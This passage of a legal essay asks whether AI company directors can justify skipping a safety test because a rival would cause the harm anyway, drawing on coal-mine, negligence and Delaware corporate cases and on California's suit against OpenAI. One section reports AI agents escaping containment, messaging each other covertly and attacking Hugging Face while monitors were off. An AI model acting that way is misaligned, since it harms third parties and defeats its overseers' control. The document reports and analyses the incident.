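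The company's own consultants undermined its case by reporting that Asian demand for this type of American coal was likely to grow. The objectors also pointed out that the company contradicted itself when it said it could export its own coal to Asia if European demand dried up, but assumed that the American mines would not do the same.

The minister had found only that "a significant degree" of substitution was likely, but had still concluded that the mine would be roughly neutral for the climate. Holgate could not reconcile these statements.

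### What this evidence would look like for an AI release

The directors in the three-week case make a similar claim when they say an early release would draw customers away from a less careful company. They would probably have the most trouble explaining what happens to the rival's product afterwards. A rival that loses customers still has its model, spare computing capacity and a reason to cut prices. It may find new users, just as American mines could find new buyers in Asia. The number of customers who switch therefore overstates how much the release reduces use of the rival's model.

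An AI developer could succeed with less displacement than the Whitehaven mine needed, if its model is safer than its rival's. The mine needed nearly complete substitution because a tonne of coal does roughly the same harm whoever digs it up. With the earlier harms of 4 for the careful company and 10 for its rival, and no gain in influence, the careful company's release only has to reduce the chance of the rival's release by more than 40 percentage points. But the board that skipped its test doesn't know whether the company's filters are better than the rival's. If they are no better, the two harms are equal and even complete displacement only breaks even.

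At Whitehaven, it was the objectors who relied on influence. John Ashton, a former British climate diplomat, told the planning inquiry that Britain had used its own restraint on coal to persuade other countries to burn less, and that the mine would seriously damage its ability to do so. The company dismissed this kind of objection as "virtue signalling". Holgate held that the minister had a legal duty to explain how he had resolved the issue. A board that breaks its own safety rule may lose the same kind of influence.

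### The Supreme Court's change of direction

The US Supreme Court has since made cases like *WildEarth* harder to win. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of northern Utah, and a lower court faulted it for not examining the effects of the extra drilling and refining. In 2025 the justices reversed that decision 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, they ruled that the board did not have to consider the effects of projects separate from the railway in time or place, and that the lower court had not deferred to it enough. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, as summing up the principle of judicial review in these cases in one word, "Deference".

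The ruling doesn't decide whether an agency may assume perfect substitution, so the reasoning in *WildEarth* could survive. But an agency that no longer has to study the effects of burning the coal doesn't need to argue that substitution cancels them out. Challengers can still call an agency's assumption of perfect substitution irrational, though judges will probably be slower to agree. Three justices thought the result followed from earlier cases, and the law firm Fredrikson expects lower courts to disagree about how much has changed.

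A challenger who wins in court may still not stop the project. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a court can send an analysis back for more work while leaving the approval in place, which is what happened with the Wyoming leases.

The Australian and English decisions don't depend on NEPA, and English law has moved in the opposite direction. In June 2024, the UK Supreme Court held in *Finch*, the case Holgate relied on, that a council considering an oil project had to assess the emissions from burning the oil.

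### When the whole industry skips a precaution

Directors might point to what rivals already do and argue that hardly anyone in the industry waits for an outside test. American negligence law has had an answer to this argument since a 1932 case about two tugs, one of them called the T.J. Hooper. In 1928, the tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Other tugs had received radio forecasts of bad weather and taken shelter. These two had no working radio sets, which tug owners did not generally supply.

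In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy anyway. He accepted that the usual practice is generally the prudent one, but said a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. He wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

This would stop an AI company from treating its competitors' habits as a complete defence, but it doesn't show that reasonable care required the outside test. The test would cost the company three weeks of sales, whereas a radio was cheap. The person suing would also have to show that the test would have exposed the fault and that the company would have fixed it. But unlike the tug owners, who had never promised to carry radios, the AI company had written its precaution down. A court could treat that as evidence that the precaution was reasonable, but not as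 proof, since a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does.

### Two fires and a falling boy

Under the usual legal test of causation, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened but for its conduct, so a careless company can argue that the victim would have suffered anyway. Courts make an exception when two causes were each sufficient to produce the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a landowner said that a fire started by a railway engine had burned his property, and the railway pointed to other fires in the area. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway would be liable if its fire was a substantial element in the damage, even if that fire had merged with another that would have done the same damage alone. Without this exception, two careless people could each escape liability by blaming the other,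 as Parfit's two shooters could.

That exception applies only if a second fire was actually burning. Showing that a rival was merely ready to cause the harm usually helps a defendant even less. A gunman, for example, can't defend himself by proving that another gunman was waiting round the corner, because the law treats the person who did cause the harm as responsible.

Courts have been more lenient when the victim was about to die anyway. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's wire as he fell, and was electrocuted. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that if the fall would have killed him, the company would not be liable for his death, only for any suffering the shock caused.

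Suppose a criminal uses our careful company's model to shut down a hospital, and could have used the rival's instead. The company might compare the hospital to the falling boy, but he was already in mid-air, while the hospital was only at some risk from the rival's model. These cases suggest that the company would not necessarily be excused because the rival's model was available. The criminal's own choice to attack would be a better defence, because a court might treat it as the real cause of the harm.

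### Staying in office to keep out someone worse

Franz Schlegelberger's argument had the same form as the directors', but his crimes have nothing in common with releasing software early.

An American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Schlegelberger, the acting head of Germany's Ministry of Justice in 1941 and 1942, in the 1947 Justice Case. He said he had stayed in office because a worse man would have replaced him and the police would have taken over the work of the courts. The judges agreed there was much truth in this, because both things happened after he left. They convicted him anyway and sentenced him to life in prison. He had done the regime's dirty work himself to keep his ministry in Hitler's favour, including using the courts to persecute Jews and Poles. The judges called it "a poor excuse" that the police had gone on to kill even more people.

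The directors would struggle before a court that reasoned this way, because proving that the rival was worse would not be enough. But the tribunal was dealing with acts that nobody may commit for any reason. Skipping a safety test is not such an act, so a board could rely on the competitive-necessity argument unless another law prohibited the release.

### Which of these tests could apply to directors

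| What the court required | Cases | What "someone else would do it" can achieve | Fit with a mission-breach claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of substitution | *WildEarth*, *Gloucester*, Whitehaven | It can offset the harm, if evidence shows by how much | Close on the facts, but directors face less scrutiny |
| Reasonable care, whatever others do | *The T.J. Hooper* | It is some evidence of what is prudent | Partial, because directors' duties are looser |
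| Responsibility for one's own act | *Anderson*, Schlegelberger | Very little | Poor where the mission describes a result |

The substitution cases are the closest comparison because a mission to benefit humanity describes a result, and the directors' defence is a prediction about that result. Holgate's two requirements would be a good basis for questioning the directors, or for a board to question itself before voting.

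The coal cases are hard to apply to private companies because they involved public decisions. The Bureau of Land Management had to publish its reasons and could defend itself only with those reasons. Directors of a private company usually don't have to publish theirs, and the business judgment rule protects them. If they record in their minutes only that a rival would take the customers, they have done about as much analysis as the Bureau did. A claimant could cite *WildEarth* to argue that the directors' decision was not an informed one, but a judge in a company case would not have to follow it.

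*Gloucester* is even less like a case about a board's decision. The barrister Josie Walker explains in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019) that the court was deciding for itself whether the mine should go ahead, while most of the leading climate cases only review whether somebody else's decision was lawful. A judge hearing a mission-breach claim would not normally decide afresh whether a release was wise.

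The company had to prove the offset it claimed. Directors would have to do the same only if the burden of proof shifted to them, as it did to the board that wanted to sell the Manhattan hospital.

A developer can create the missing record by publishing its reasons, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do for some decisions that depend on their rivals' actions. A claimant could then do what Briscoe did and check those reasons against the company's own sources. But a voluntary promise to publish reasons doesn't oblige a court to review them as strictly as it would review an agency's reasons.

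*The T.J. Hooper* concerns what a business owes to the people it injures. Directors' carelessness can make their company liable to a victim without being serious enough to remove the protection of the business judgment rule. A claimant could therefore win a negligence case over a release but lose a mission-breach claim over it.

No court appears to have applied any of these decisions to an AI developer that justified a risky release by pointing to its rivals. Musk's case against OpenAI ended because the claims were filed too late, and California sued the company only in November 2026.

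## What could defeat the defence, and claims that avoid it

The competitive-necessity argument gives directors a reason for their decision, but it doesn't show that they were informed, acted in good faith or had no conflict of interest. A board that fails any of these conditions can lose the protection of the business judgment rule, even if it is right about its rivals.

### Changing one fact at a time

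The board in the three-week case prepared badly, so suppose a better-prepared board had faced the same choice. Before the vote, its staff spent four days trying to break both models' safeguards and found that the company's filters blocked more dangerous requests than the rival's. The directors read a memo estimating that a three-week delay would lose the company a five-year government contract to the rival. They recorded their reasons, met every condition in their framework's clause on rivals, and had nothing personal to gain. They would very probably win in court, even if the estimate later proved wrong.

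Each row of the table changes one of those facts and leaves the rest alone.

| Fact changed | Protection at risk | The directors' likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody assessed the rival or the cost of waiting | Being informed | We know our industry |
| Lawyers wrote the memo a week after the vote | Being informed, perhaps good faith | It records what we thought at the time |
| The board hid its use of the clause | None directly, unless the clause is legally binding | A policy is only a guide |
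| Most directors earned a bonus if the model shipped that month | Having no conflict | The bonus was too small to matter |
| The government customer had offered to wait | A rational purpose | It might have changed its mind |
| The board ignored a warning that the filters failed | Good faith | We weighed the warning and accepted the risk |

If nobody assessed the rival, the claimant can allege gross negligence, as in *Van Gorkom*. The standard is low enough that a short memo with mediocre estimates might satisfy it. But proving gross negligence can shift the burden of proof to the directors. In *Cede v. Technicolor* (1993), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who had failed to take proper care had to prove that a sale of their company was entirely fair. If a court extended this to a product launch, evenly balanced evidence about rivals would no longer favour the directors.

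A memo written after the vote isn't damning by itself, since companies often write up their minutes later. The emails from before the vote matter more. If they discuss only quarterly sales, a judge could infer that the directors weren't thinking about humanity when they voted.

Directors don't automatically lose the rule's protection by hiding the use of the clause, because a framework is usually just company policy. But hiding it does suggest that they expected objections. If the board also skipped the comparison with the rival's safeguards, the clause would show that the company knew it needed to make that comparison.

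To find a conflict of interest, Delaware courts generally look for a benefit that matters to the director personally and that shareholders don't share. The conflict must also usually affect a majority of the board, or someone who controls the board. A bonus tied to the launch date is a better example than ordinary share ownership. Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both of OpenAI's boards after the restructuring, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. It says these relationships may create conflicts, but they would matter to a claim over an early release only if the companies stood to gain from the timing.

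Evidence that the company could have delayed deployment is of limited use against the business judgment rule, because courts don't ask whether directors chose the best option. It is stronger evidence against the claim that the company couldn't wait. If the customer had offered to wait and the directors knew it, a delay would not have caused the loss they predicted. OpenAI's directors would also have to explain why a delay was unacceptable this time. According to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and met no pushback.

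Ignoring a known danger is the most serious of the six, because a Delaware company can't excuse its directors from paying damages for bad faith. In a 2006 case about Disney, the state's Supreme Court held that directors who consciously disregard their duties act in bad faith. It applied similar reasoning to product safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, a shareholder alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety, and the court let the claim go ahead.

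The directors would cite a 2009 decision about Citigroup instead. Shareholders said the bank's board had ignored warnings about risky mortgages, and the Court of Chancery dismissed most of the case because judging business risk is the directors' job. The law here therefore gives directors a stronger reason to deliberate than to be careful. A board that discussed the warning about its filters for an hour and then released the model would probably be safer from liability than one that never discussed it, although the public would face the same danger.

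### What OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

An October 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and California Attorney General Rob Bonta also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

The words "any other interest" go further than a ban on pursuing profit. They also exclude the company's prestige, its employees' jobs and its survival as ends in themselves. But they don't exclude the competitive-necessity argument. Suppose the minutes of the early release contained one of these three reasons:

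- Waiting would cost us $200 million.
- Waiting would cost us influence over how the industry behaves, which the mission needs.
- Waiting would cost us $200 million, which we need for safety research.

The rule prohibits the first reason, allows the second and probably allows the third. A well-advised board can restate almost any version of the first reason as the third, so the rule mainly catches directors who are careless about what they write down, or whose emails contradict their minutes.

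Delaware's parallel document, the Statement of No Objection, ranks interests a little differently. State AG Report, a law-firm publication, describes it as requiring that the business "prioritizes public safety and security over shareholder interests". That puts safety above money, but not necessarily above other ways AI might benefit humanity. A director could still argue under either document that some danger now was worth a better outcome later.

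The memorandum makes a claim easier to prove. A claimant who relies on its rule has to show what the directors considered, which documents and testimony can establish, but not what would have happened to humanity if the company had waited. The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and reserves all of the attorney general's rights, but it sets no penalty for breaking the rule, so it isn't clear what a successful claimant would win.

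The safety committee's powers are a better safeguard against the early release. OpenAI agreed that the committee would have an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security, and that it could halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. If the board released the model without the committee's approval, the attorney general could point to the missing approval, and the directors' theory about rivals would be irrelevant. But the committee could accept that theory itself. Not For Private Gain also notes that the committee's members are part-time directors, that there is no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the business, and that OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions.

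The memorandum lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. A release doesn't require that notice, so she couldn't use this provision to hire experts to review one.

In September 2025, after deaths connected with chatbots, Bonta and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, wrote to OpenAI that ensuring safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission", as quoted in Value the Markets' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. A mission-breach claim over safety would therefore not have been surprising from either office, but when Bonta sued OpenAI fourteen months later, he chose other claims.

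### The Hugging Face break-in

According to Not For Private Gain, the trouble began about two months before the attack, when models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. From 12 May, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages on an improvised message board. Staff noticed the messages that month but didn't understand their significance.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. Soon afterwards, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the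 attack. The automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests.

A director defending these decisions by citing competition would need to say what OpenAI would have lost by stopping the tests on 27 June, or by leaving them off for another week after 4 July. It would probably not have lost much, since it later paused some training for two weeks and was still one of the two leading developers that September.

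### California's suit

The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the state had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September. Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered Bonta's subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages.

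Bonta brings two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Neither is a claim for breach of charitable trust. The opening pages of the complaint don't mention the charitable purpose or the 2025 memorandum, and Bonta writes that AI developers must act safely "like any business".

Bonta also names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside OpenAI Group. A mission-breach claim would protect the charity's assets, whereas this suit could take money from them. He may have thought the ordinary claims were easier to prove. He had heard the argument for a mission-breach claim from a coalition, which urged him in a May 2026 letter publicised by the Economic Security Project to check whether OpenAI was keeping to the memorandum. He reserved his rights in the memorandum, so he could presumably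 still bring a charity claim.

The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted each of the more than 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack, they would owe at least $85 million. Either sum is small for a company worth over a trillion dollars, so the orders to change its practices matter more.

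OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be picking on one company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. He added that the company had worked extensively to understand and address it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists some of the steps he cited, including stronger safeguards and the publication of independent reports.

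This is closer to the tug owners' argument in *The T.J. Hooper*, that nobody else carried a radio, than to competitive necessity, because Pusateri doesn't claim that rivals forced OpenAI to take the risk. It could also help the state, which calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If every major laboratory had identified the problem before July, OpenAI should have seen it coming. The reply is much better for the company if they identified it only afterwards.

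The claims were still unproven in November, and IBTimes UK noted that no court had ruled on them. On 22 November Bonta still described the suit in his newsletter as an attempt to hold OpenAI accountable, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### How the argument could return in a nuisance case

California's Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To prove fraud under this law, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people. If OpenAI said it monitored its tests constantly and it didn't, the statement was misleading whatever its rivals were doing. To prove that a practice was unlawful, the state can rely on a breach of another law. Neither claim involves deciding whether OpenAI helped or harmed humanity overall.

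The nuisance claim, by contrast, leaves room for the defence. California courts treat a public nuisance as a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and they decide what is unreasonable partly by weighing the harm against the social value of the defendant's conduct. They often use a similar test for unfair business practices. OpenAI could argue that its research has enormous social value, and that a court order against the company would mostly benefit less careful developers.

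The outcome may depend on which conduct the court weighs. Suppose a company's research brings society 1,000 units of benefit, and its unmonitored tests cause 10 units of expected harm but speed up the research slightly, which is worth 2 units. The company wins if the court weighs the harm against the benefit of the whole research programme, but loses if the court weighs it against only the 2 units gained by leaving the monitors off. IBTimes UK reports that the state compares the potential harm with the social value of "unsafe testing", which is the second approach. A court that follows it would in effect be applying the distinction between the general and specific necessity claims.

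Even if the court agrees to consider the competitive-necessity argument, it is weaker here than in a mission-breach claim. The business judgment rule protects directors against claims by their own company, its shareholders and the people who enforce its purpose, but it doesn't protect the company against claims by the public. The court would decide for itself how useful the conduct was, and an honest mistake about rivals would not be a sufficient defence.

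The state also has an advantage if it seeks a preliminary injunction. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a public body will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, courts presume that refusing the injunction would harm the public more than granting it would harm the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it faces grave or irreparable harm. OpenAI would therefore have to produce evidence of how a pause would harm it, and the state would not have to prove that the harm would be small.

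The nuisance claim has its own weaknesses. Nuisance law is about harm to the public, but the agents attacked particular organisations, so the state relies heavily on the danger to everyone with an internet-connected computer. Courts also disagree about how far to extend such claims. A California appeal court upheld one against manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for homes, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one over opioids in 2021, partly because it thought nuisance law was a poor way to regulate products.

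### Suits that treat competition as the fault

Other claimants have cited competition as a reason to blame OpenAI. In a June 2026 complaint, the Florida Attorney General alleges that an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" drove the harms ChatGPT caused. The complaint makes ten claims, including two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. By November, at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT's alleged effects on users, according to the Associated Press. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack.

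A private suit makes a claim that closely resembles the three-week case. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), competition led Altman to overrule his safety team before the launch of GPT-4o and squeeze months of safety testing into a week. Nobody has proved this in court, but if it is true, a jury could treat the pressure from rivals as a motive for carelessness.

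Evidence that supports the directors' competitive-necessity argument can also hurt the company in an injury suit. Suppose the minutes show that the board knew the filters were untested and released the model anyway because of a rival. The minutes would help the directors against a mission-breach claim because they show a considered decision, but an injured person could use them to prove that the company knew about the danger. In California, a jury can award punitive damages against a company whose leaders acted despicably and with conscious disregard for other people's safety.

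### Laws that make a developer follow its own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes it illegal for some developers to breach their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. Only the attorney general can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

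Nothing in the law excuses a breach because a rival was about to launch. The attorney general would have to show what the framework required and that the company didn't do it, and in the three-week case the minutes would prove both.

Directors have better ways to avoid liability than pleading necessity. A company can write a clause on rivals into the framework, so that an early release complies with it. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, or keep its stricter promises in a different document. Not For Private Gain thinks OpenAI has done something like this last option with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy SB 53 and European rules. Under the older *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI works with outsiders to test its safeguards, whereas under the newer document it "may solicit and obtain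 input". A board that broke a testing promise made only in the older document could argue that SB 53 didn't apply to that promise.

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 was about the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as having "High" cyber capability. The group said the framework required protections against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that those protections were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, which it said this one had not been shown to do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

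OpenAI didn't need to mention its rivals, because a company that writes its own rule can defend itself more simply by pointing to an ambiguous sentence in it than by making a prediction about the whole industry. The dispute doesn't appear to have produced a ruling, and the title page of Bonta's November complaint doesn't cite SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have covered dangers that a company's framework overlooked, but it would also have let directors argue that a risk was reasonable because a rival was already imposing it. The final law largely follows California's approach and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

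If three weeks of early sales are worth $200 million, a $1 million penalty won't deter anybody. But the business judgment rule doesn't protect directors who deliberately have their company break the law. In a 2011 case, after an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people, Delaware's Court of Chancery explained that directors may not knowingly run a company unlawfully, even if they think doing so will be profitable.

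If SB 53 makes the testing rule binding, directors who knowingly vote to break it probably lose the protection of the business judgment rule, whatever their motive. A shareholder could then sue them on the company's behalf to recover the fine and any other losses, without having to prove how the decision affected humanity. The 2% ownership threshold for enforcing a public benefit corporation's balancing duty would probably not apply, because this claim is about the duty to obey the law.

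### Writing a defence that a court can test

A company that sincerely expects to need the competitive-necessity argument could write rules for using it. The terms in the table's right-hand column are illustrative.

| Term | Wording that leaves the decision to the board | Wording a court could test |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A competitor has changed the risk landscape | A named competitor has released a model that matches ours on a named cyber test and answers at least twice as many dangerous requests |
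| Review | The board may seek outside views | A reviewer whom the company cannot dismiss reports within seven days, before any release |
| Proof | The board believes that release serves the mission | The company shows that waiting would probably cause more harm than releasing |
| Expiry | None | Permission lapses after 30 days, or when the competitor withdraws its model |

The board in the three-week case might satisfy the trigger, since its rival's model was already on sale. But it would fail on proof, because nobody can compare the harm from releasing with the harm from waiting without knowing whether the filters work. The reviewer would probably tell the board to spend the remaining two weeks testing the filters.

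Where the company puts these terms matters as much as how it words them. A board can usually amend a framework by itself, but amending the certificate of incorporation generally requires the stockholders' approval too. Delaware law also allows the certificate to limit the board's powers, and OpenAI used this to write its mission-only rule for safety decisions.

A certificate probably can't decide which side bears the burden of proof in court, but it could deny the board the power to release a model in breach of the framework unless the reviewer has found the release necessary. A claimant would then only have to show that the reviewer had made no such finding. An attorney general could ask for the same term in an agreement like the 2025 memorandum, along with money for experts to examine releases as well as transactions.

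Directors could reasonably object that seven days is too long in an emergency. If criminals were already using a rival's model to attack hospitals, a company might want to give its own model to the people defending those hospitals. The terms could give named defenders immediate access while the reviewer considered a wider release.

They could also object that nobody can prove what would have happened without a release, so a company that carries the burden of proof will always have to wait. That wait is acceptable for a three-week test, but for a safeguard that might take years to build, the burden could amount to a permanent ban. The terms might therefore let the company reapply every few months with new evidence and require the reviewer to give reasons for each refusal.
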